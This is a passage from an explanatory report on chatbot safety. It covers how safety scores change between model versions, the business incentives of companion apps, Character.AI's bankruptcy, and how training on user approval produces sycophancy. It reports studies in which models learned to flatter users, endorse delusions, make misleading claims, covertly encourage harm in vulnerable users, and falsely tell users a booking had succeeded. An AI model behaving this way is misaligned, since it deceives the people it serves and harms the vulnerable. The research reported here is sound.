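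*DelusionEval* contains a clearer example of the same problem. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, endorsed delusions in 9.0% of replies, less often than Claude Opus 4.7, and it never helped with self-harm. But it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies, compared with 47.4% for Claude. A test that counted only harmful replies would rank Qwen above Claude, though a person in danger would probably be worse off with Qwen. CCDH found a similar difference between My AI and Claude. Both usually refused to help with an attack, but only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of it.

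In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues found that only 5.4% of all replies were refusals, and that refusal rates varied less between models than between subjects. Most of the difference between the models' results must therefore come from what they wrote when they did answer.

### How one assistant changes between versions

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with most new models. The main score in these cards is the share of replies that don't break the company's rules, so a perfect score is 1. One test, for emotional reliance, checks for replies that encourage what OpenAI calls "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". In an addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that the score on this test rose from 0.507 in the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 0.976 in the October version, while the mental-health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

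Within two months, ChatGPT went from failing about half of the emotional-reliance test to passing nearly all of it. The true improvement was probably smaller, because OpenAI builds these tests around cases its existing models handle badly, which lowers the older model's score. Even so, a study of ChatGPT from August 2025 would have been a poor guide to ChatGPT in October.

Later updates brought losses as well as gains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the card for two models added to ChatGPT in August 2026: Sol, and the smaller Luna, which free users appear to get. It was the first card to include separate tests for under-18s.

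| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-18s: sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Under-18s: eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Under-18s: emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| All users: self-harm, single reply | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| All users: self-harm, long simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

In the last two rows, Sol did as well as its predecessor when OpenAI scored single replies about self-harm, but in long conversations with a simulated user, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression. It released the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tried the model with real users. It said it would keep monitoring the model and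 look into why the two kinds of test gave different results. OpenAI's explanation is plausible because the simulated users are deliberately difficult, but outsiders can't check it without the data from real users.

Two months later, Luna's under-18 score for sexual content fell from 0.984 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.904 for GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). If the score is a simple share of acceptable replies, as in OpenAI's other tests, the failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%.

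According to the August card, the test measures how well the model follows stricter rules for teenagers, which forbid romantic role-play among other things. OpenAI draws the examples from some of the hardest real conversations, including attempts to get around the rules, and runs the tests without the filters and other protections that ChatGPT adds to the model. A teenager would therefore see sexual content in far fewer than one reply in ten. The fall means the filters have more to catch, which matters most if OpenAI's systems misclassify a teenager as an adult and don't apply the teen protections.

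The fall of 0.08 may be partly due to chance. OpenAI wrote that it observed no statistically significant differences between the August under-18 results and those of the GPT-5.5 models. If that includes the rise from 0.635 to 0.808 on eating disorders, the tests must be quite small.

By contrast, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of the same generation, applied its boundaries for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's models show a similar split in *DelusionEval*. Between versions 2.5 and 3.1, the rate of endorsing delusions fell from 59.8% to 32.1% in Gemini Pro but rose from 47.7% to 61.9% in the cheaper Flash-Lite. A company can therefore improve its best model while the one that many people use gets worse. Small models aren't always worse, though, since GPT-5.4 Mini endorsed fewer delusions than the full GPT-5.4.

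Better scores for a model also don't guarantee that the rest of the product works. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, testers talked for up to an hour about self-harm or about hiding an eating disorder without triggering an alert to a parent (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

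## How chatbot companies earn money and what that rewards

A chatbot company has to run its model on expensive chips each time a user sends a message, while a social network can show someone one more post for almost nothing. Running the model was Character.AI's largest cost, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Whether long conversations are profitable depends on how the company charges, though critics often accuse chatbot companies of neglecting safety to profit from them.

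### Five sources of revenue

| Source | Effect of one more message | What brings in more money |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Costs money | Users who keep renewing |
| Advertising | Earns money if ad income is higher than the computing cost | Time spent in the app |
| Paid extras | Costs money unless it leads to a purchase | Users who want more than the basic product |
| Sales to businesses | Earns money if the price is per use, costs money if it is per employee | Work that customers find worth paying for |
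| Support from a larger platform | Costs money | Benefits to the owner's other products |

Character.AI made most of its 2025 revenue from a **flat subscription** of $9.99 a month, which included features such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. A subscriber who sends ten times as many messages pays the same fee but costs about ten times as much to serve. The cost of serving free users is a sales expense, and Sacra notes that users often upgrade when they reach the limits of the free version.

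Of the business models, advertising rewards engagement most directly. Advertisers usually pay each time an ad appears or someone clicks on it, and longer conversations leave room for more ads.

**Paid extras** are one-off purchases inside the app. The company earns nothing from the messages themselves, but a user who is attached to a character may be more willing to buy something for the next conversation.

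Model developers that sell to businesses charge other companies by the amount of text processed, or charge employers a fee per employee. Employers want tasks finished, so they usually don't want long conversations. But when the customer is a companion app, the model developer also earns more from long romantic chats.

**Support from a larger platform.** Google and Meta can pay for their chatbots out of advertising elsewhere, so they can afford both to end risky conversations and to give away unlimited use. However, Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads and posts people see, so a chat can still earn money later on Facebook or Instagram.

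Most large companies combine several of these sources, and one company can have different incentives for its free and paying users.

### The value of a heavy user

The monthly margin on one user is

*M* = *P* + (*a* − *c*)*m*

where *P* is the subscription price, *a* is the average advertising income per message, *c* is the computing cost per message and *m* is the number of messages. If a share *r* of users stays from each month to the next, the company can expect *M* in the first month, *rM* in the second, *r*²*M* in the third and so on. These add up to a lifetime value of *M*/(1 − *r*).

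In this invented example, an app spends $0.002 to answer each message. The first two rows below show a version with a $10 subscription and no ads, and the last two show a free version that earns $0.003 per message from ads.

| User | Messages a month | Retention | Monthly margin | Average stay | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, subscription | 1,000 | 0.80 | $8 | 5 months | $40 |
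| Heavy, subscription | 4,000 | 0.95 | $2 | 20 months | $40 |
| Light, ads | 1,000 | 0.80 | $1 | 5 months | $5 |
| Heavy, ads | 4,000 | 0.95 | $4 | 20 months | $80 |

With the subscription, the heavy user is worth no more to the company than the light user. The heavy user sends four times as many messages, and the cost of serving them takes up most of the fee. Only the heavy user's longer stay makes up for this. If the heavy user stayed no longer than the light user, the heavy user's value would fall to $10. Above 5,000 messages a month, the company would lose money however long the user stayed. A subscription business therefore does best with people who feel attached enough to renew but don't send many messages.

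With advertising, however, every message makes a profit if *a* is greater than *c*, and the heavy user is worth 16 times as much as the light one. If *a* is less than *c*, each message from a free user loses money, and ads only reduce the loss.

Cheaper computing also gives companies more reason to encourage heavy use. If the cost per message halved to $0.001, the light subscriber would be worth $45 and the heavy subscriber $120. A company that is indifferent to long conversations today could have a strong reason to encourage them in a year or two, even if its prices stayed the same.

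The formula leaves out fixed costs and the cost of attracting users, and assumes that retention stays the same each month. It also can't show that more messages cause people to stay. Some people may both use an app heavily and renew because they like it. If so, pushing light users to chat more would raise costs without improving retention.

### What safeguards cost

Suppose a chatbot refers a distressed user to a crisis line, and the user closes the app 50 messages earlier than they otherwise would. The company would gain or lose a trivial amount, saving 10 cents in computing on the hypothetical subscription or losing 5 cents on the version with ads.

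The company's larger risk is that the user doesn't come back. If referrals lowered the heavy subscriber's retention from 0.95 to 0.94, lifetime value would fall from $40 to about $33. The same drop for the light subscriber, from 0.80 to 0.79, would cost only about $2. A safeguard that annoys people therefore costs the most in a business that depends on very loyal users, as many companion apps do.

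Filters raise the cost of each message. If checking messages and replies added 10% to computing costs, the light subscriber's value would fall by $1, to $39. The heavy subscriber's value would fall to $24, because the margin on that subscriber was already thin.

Age checks cost a company money before the user has paid anything. If a check turned away 100 of 1,000 people who would have subscribed, the company would lose $4,000 in expected value, plus the price of the check. Some of those people would be children whom the app shouldn't have admitted, and others would be adults who didn't want to show identification to a romance app.

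All these effects could be smaller in practice, or reversed. A user who gets good help in a crisis may trust the product more, and parents may prefer an app with age limits that work. The formula also leaves out lawsuits, which can cost a company more than the person harmed would have paid in many years of subscriptions.

### Developers of romantic chatbots

Some developers of small companion apps have described these incentives openly. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026), The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four people who had built one.

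Noé Campo built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks. It had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month from subscriptions. The site allowed ten free messages a day and charged $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more, so at most eight users were paying. Campo said that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible". Seewa's users had sent only around 5,000 messages. If each message cost $0.002, an invented figure, all of them would have cost $10, which suggests that the cap was mainly meant to sell subscriptions.

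Other features were also sales tools. Users could design a character's appearance for free, but had to pay when they clicked "create". If someone hadn't replied for several days, an automated system sent an email based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" That email costs almost nothing to send and is an attempt to raise *r* in the arithmetic above.

HereHaven, a similar small app built by Dennis Colley in Canada, instead gave free users unlimited messages. Paying users got longer replies, more personas and several chats at once with the same character.

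The Bureau's only figures on time spent came from Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter in London and has since sold it. Luong said the average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform and the top 1% spent three to four hours. If those figures are right, the top 1% accounted for roughly 6% to 8% of total time on the platform. Luong said the impetus was to "just maximise engagement". OpenCharacter let users connect their own models, including some whose safety training other people had removed. Luong had read many of the chats and found some "quite disturbing".

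Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania, said that developers who only want money "drop all guardrails", but also that stronger age checks would drive users away. AICHIKI had raised its stated minimum age from 13 to 16, and Fancsiki and his wife personally read the conversations that the app flagged.

Stricter rules at a larger company can also lead users to apps like these. After Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers advertised to them there. Colley, who estimated that HereHaven's core users were about 16 to 25, was "totally trying to capitalise on it". Luong got OpenCharacter's first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed asked users for no proof of age beyond ticking a box.

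Privacy was weak too. Seewa told users that their conversations were encrypted, but Campo could read all of them.

The four developers who agreed to talk are a small and possibly unusual sample, and they supplied the usage figures themselves. Their accounts are still useful evidence of motive, because the developers had little to gain from describing their sales tactics this way. The accounts are less useful for judging large companies, which have more to lose from a scandal.

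### Character.AI's finances

Character.AI had the kind of engagement these developers wanted. Its reported average of 120 minutes a day was four times Luong's figure for OpenCharacter. But it still ran out of money, and the company behind it, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets or the repayment of its debts.

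In a court application the next day, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the application and lists figures from chief executive Colin Adams's sworn declaration, which it takes from Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The advertising figure below comes from Rijo, and the 2026 costs are monthly averages for January to August.

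| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8m |
| Computing, 2025 | $10m |
| Computing, 2026 | $7.0m |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | $2.5m |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | $2.8m |
| Advertising revenue after 13 months of growth | $2.5m |
| All revenue at its peak | $5.3m |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8m to $9m |

Even in its best month, the company's revenue would not have covered its average monthly computing bill for 2026. Monthly subscription revenue was at times below $1m and peaked at $2.8m, equivalent to about 280,000 subscribers paying $9.99 each. That is a small fraction of its monthly users, who numbered 20 million in early 2025 and about 12 million according to the declaration.

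Character.AI introduced ads in mid-2025, and its ad revenue grew fivefold from $0.5m a month. This covered only about 36% of the average computing bill. In the formula, *a* was well below *c*, so a typical extra message from a free user probably lost money. This is a rough estimate because the computing bill may include some training as well as replies.

The company also cut its costs. Adams wrote that it had moved to cheaper chips and begun adapting other developers' downloadable models instead of building its own from scratch. The monthly computing bill fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, though probably in part because the company lost users.

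Legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but Koebler reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without them. The figures support this, since computing and salaries alone cost about $9.5m a month, $4.2m more than the company earned in its best month. Its legal problems also led it to restrict teenagers' use, and its banker said that litigation and regulation had put off buyers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. In January, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms, Fortune (2026) reported.

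High engagement did not make the company profitable. Adams wrote that it had struggled with profitability "at all times", yet investors valued it at $1bn in 2023, presumably because its large, devoted audience might become profitable later. A company that depends on investors can therefore have a strong incentive to increase use even while it loses money on each message.

Other companion apps may have done better. Companion apps earned $150m in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). At its peak rate, Character.AI would have earned about $16m in three months, roughly a tenth of that. The Bureau cites a much higher estimate from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which put the UK companion sector's revenue at £1.3bn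 in 2024. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the money comes through websites or the institute defined the sector very broadly. Neither figure measures profit.

### The sale of Character.AI

The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed in November and was still awaiting court approval on 5 December 2026. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, a judge required Character.AI to reveal the buyer's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

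Its opening offer was $10m. The winning bid was worth over $32m in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The News International puts the cash part at $24.7m. Disney will pay another $20m, mainly for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Together the two bids total about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation.

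The main dispute over the sale of Character.AI is about users' conversations. Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the $10m deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer. Character.AI says it is transferring adults' chats only so those users can keep their accounts and histories. The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. If the deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

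### Advertising in ChatGPT and Anthropic's objection

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and started the test in the United States in February. The ads were for adults using the free version or the $8-a-month Go subscription. More expensive subscriptions had no ads. OpenAI said it would label the ads and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers would not influence those answers or see users' conversations. It also said it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it.

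OpenAI also ruled out ads for users it knew or predicted to be under 18, and ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. In those conversations *a* is zero, so a long exchange with a distressed free user only costs OpenAI money. This removes the direct reward for prolonging some of the riskiest conversations, provided that OpenAI correctly identifies the user's age and the subject. OpenAI still gains if the same person returns later to ask about a subject where ads are allowed, such as running shoes.

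Anthropic took the opposite position in February, when it announced that Claude would remain free of ads. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to keep people chatting longer and returning more often, while the most useful conversation might be short. It promoted the decision in Super Bowl commercials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them dishonest and said that OpenAI wanted to reach the many people who can't pay for a subscription.

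Both arguments have some force. Anthropic's is consistent with the arithmetic, since ads make heavy use far more valuable. But Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and businesses and has a much smaller consumer audience than OpenAI, so it gave up less by refusing ads. It also left room to change its mind, saying it would explain why if it did. Altman's point matters for safety as well as access, because people who can't afford one company's assistant may turn to a worse free product.

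There is little evidence yet on whether ads have made ChatGPT less safe. GPT-5.5 did comparatively well in the conversations about suicide that Liao and colleagues collected, but they began collecting them only about three months into the ad test. That was probably too early to detect an effect, since advertising would mostly affect safety through later decisions about how to train the model and design the product.

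## Training chatbots on what users approve of

The way a company earns money can affect its chatbot's replies through training. When a company trains its chatbot on signs that users liked a reply, the chatbot produces more replies of that kind, whether or not they help the user. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery or dependence.

### From feedback to replies

People can give feedback by choosing the better of two replies, clicking a thumbs-up or giving a number of stars. Companies can also record what users do, such as whether they write back, ask the chatbot to try again or open the app the next day. This data costs almost nothing to collect, while paid raters are slow and expensive.

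The company then trains a reward model to give each reply a score that predicts the feedback. For choices between two replies, A and B, the usual formula is

*P*(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

where *d* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean an even chance. If A leads by one point, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. With data on usage, the reward model instead predicts the outcome the company wants, such as another message from the user.

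A company can use the scores without changing the chatbot. In best-of-*N* selection, the chatbot writes *N* replies to each message and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Alternatively, the company can use reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot answers many practice prompts and each round of training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to exp(*βr*), where *r* is the score and *β* is the strength of the training. With *β* = 1, if one reply scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7.

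Large companies combine several scores when they train a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists, among others, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The chatbot's behavior depends heavily on how much weight each score gets.

### When approval and benefit come apart

Suppose a reply's score is *r* = *w* + *b*, where *w* is the benefit to the user, as from a correct answer, and *b* is pleasantness without benefit, as from undeserved praise. Users approve of both, so the reward model learns only the sum.

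Assume *w* and *b* both follow bell curves across the replies a chatbot might write to one message, with a standard deviation of 1 for *w* and 2 for *b*. The product shows the user the reply with the highest *r* out of four. The highest of four draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the average gain in benefit is 1.03 × Cov(*w*, *r*) / SD(*r*). The table compares the selected reply with one picked at random.

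| Situation | Change in benefit | Change in pleasantness | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* and *b* independent | +0.46 | +1.84 | +2.30 |
| Covariance of −1.5 | −0.36 | +1.82 | +1.46 |
| Independent, but selecting on *w* alone | +1.03 | 0 | +1.03 |

In the top row, users benefit, but less than half as much as they would have with a perfect measure of *w*, and four fifths of the rise in the score comes from pleasantness. In the next row, the covariance is negative, so the most pleasant replies tend to be the least useful, as when someone needs to hear that they are wrong. Choosing replies by score then leaves users worse off than choosing at random would. A company that looked only at the score would see an improvement in both cases.

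The benefit starts to fall once the covariance drops below −1. Stronger selection makes both gains and losses larger. With 16 replies instead of four, the gain in the top row grows to 0.79 and the loss in the second row grows to 0.62.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that doesn't depend on bell curves. Weak training makes a behaviour more common if that behaviour and the reward have a positive covariance in the original model. Strong training gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeable replies with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even when weak training would make it less common.

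The team also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions from users who had stated a false belief. For each question, the reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-*N* selection made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. But the questions all had right answers, so the proportion could be quite different for advice about a marriage or a job.

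Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias will be worst when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because someone with a false belief will probably prefer a reply that confirms it. They didn't test this. If they are right, a user's thumbs-up is riskier to train on than a paid rater's choice.

### Chai's experiments with engagement

Chai Research, which makes one of the companion apps that eSafety examined, published an unusually open account of training chatbots for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J, a small early language model, on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

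They trained the reward models on conversations from the app. Some learned to predict whether the user would keep writing after a reply, others whether the user would ask for a new version of it. The chatbot generated four replies at each turn, and the app displayed the one that the reward model scored highest. The team assigned groups of new users to different reward models for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot used no reward model.

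| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way. In other tests with more data, conversations grew by up to 70%.

Training on whether users kept chatting lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Training on whether they accepted the reply raised retention about twice as much while barely lengthening conversations. A company that relies on subscriptions would have had good reason to prefer training on acceptance. Star ratings were less useful, partly because 84% of them were the maximum four stars.

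Choosing from four replies also costs money, since writing them takes about four times as much computing as writing one. Choosing from 16 replies lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but the team stayed with four because of the cost and the delay. Each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure how users felt or how they were doing. They argued that a social chatbot exists to be engaging and entertaining, which is a reasonable aim for an adventure story. But a lonely person who keeps writing late into the night would also have counted as a success. These past experiments don't show how Chai trains its current models.

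### Training on simulated audiences

An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small, already safety-trained Meta model and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, the model played a therapist to users who felt drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from hints in their background and encourage the harmful behavior, while it behaved normally with everyone else. In another setting, users couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, and the model learned to tell them that their ticket was booked.

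Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%. The remedies the team tried were also unreliable. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to stop the harmful replies in the therapy setting. Using another model to discard harmful conversations often helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and instead nudged users to give up on the trip.

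The study used simulated users, and the team designed the susceptible ones to reward harmful replies, so it can't show how often this happens in real products. But it does show that good average ratings and benchmark scores are weak evidence that a chatbot treats vulnerable people well. The risk is smaller with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply and can't tailor the reply to them.

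*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a milder effect with an audience not designed to reward harm. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. Both models were told to stay truthful, but after training they produced more misleading sales claims, false campaign statements, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone.

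Some of the large percentage increases are small in absolute terms. The share of one model's social media posts that contained false claims rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people shared some of the simulated audience's taste, choosing the trained model's sales pitch over the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The models wrote short advertisements and posts, so the study is only indirect evidence about long private conversations.

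### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the example above, the update gave more weight to *b*.

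Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because users had reacted well to it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

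The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

According to later reporting, user metrics played a larger part in the decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure. It had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep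 them talking, but OpenAI released it.

Choosing among several versions of a model by how often users return is best-of-*N* selection applied to whole models, so it has the same weakness as selecting single replies. A company could remove every thumbs-up from its training data and still favour pleasantness when choosing which version to release. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure, telling the Times that whether users return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

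The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman said at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored one. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

Users in the A/B test had liked HH, but many people complained about it within days of its release. One explanation is that people enjoy a compliment at first but tire of hearing it repeatedly. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Not everyone tired of GPT-4o, however, and some users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

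### Why people like agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on how sycophancy affects people. The Stanford team first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

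In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved of them. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't make it less persuasive.

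The sycophantic replies paid less attention to the other person's side, which may explain why people became less willing to make amends. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair", so they may have mistaken agreement for an independent opinion. People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than others by over two standard deviations. People are probably less alert to it in the middle of an argument with a partner.

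Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot in their experiments because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare endorsement only with disapproval, and some of the preference for endorsement may be a dislike of criticism. The experiments also measured intentions right after a single exchange. The 11 models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old.

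Another study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral option. In it, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their preference therefore had more to do with feeling understood than with a mistaken belief that its advice was better.

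### Evidence that the preference has limits

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence against the idea that users simply like flattery. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

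The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the user's side. Even so, talking to it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than no chatbot did. Users found it less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

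The results may differ from those of the other experiments partly because the studies compared different things. The two earlier studies compared agreement with neutrality or disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount of agreement with much more of it. People may like agreement up to a point and find it annoying beyond that. The subject also matters, since a decision about savings involves less pride than a quarrel with a friend. None of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks resembled a crisis or a long relationship with a companion chatbot, so their results are more reassuring about everyday decisions than about the conversations that worry clinicians.

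The same study has the broadest recent data on how sycophantic chatbots are. The researchers sent the 60 opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. If competition for users were steadily driving sycophancy up, a comparison this large should show some sign of it. But the comparison covered only first replies, and sycophancy might grow over a longer conversation.

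### What approval gets right, and the fixes

User approval contains useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored these ratings would miss many bad answers. Selecting answers with the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested made the chatbot more truthful on most questions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot made people more accurate. A pleasant tone can also be beneficial if it helps a distressed person keep talking. Companies therefore have good reason to keep using feedback and to correct it where it is misleading.

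One proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a reply agrees only by what it leaves out. It also requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is often impossible when a user describes only one side of a family dispute.

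OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Surveys that ask people weeks later whether the advice was good would bring the score closer to *w*. Counting returning users might not, since people also return out of attachment.

OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy, which its competitor Anthropic had been using since 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned to let users choose between several personalities, though this could make sycophancy worse for those who choose the most flattering one.

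Later OpenAI models seem much less sycophantic. OpenAI said this of GPT-5 when it launched in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. *DelusionEval* independently found that the newer GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o did. OpenAI still wanted people to use ChatGPT, so a commercial assistant can evidently become far less sycophantic without giving up on popularity. Grok 4.20's much higher rate of endorsing delusions may reflect a greater weight on approval, less effort to correct for it, or something unrelated. *DelusionEval* measured replies, not training, so it can't separate these explanations.

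After the correction, some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is good evidence that OpenAI was under commercial pressure, but not that it responded by making the model more flattering. ChatGPT scored much better on OpenAI's own test for emotional reliance that month than it had in August.

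## Design features that prolong conversations

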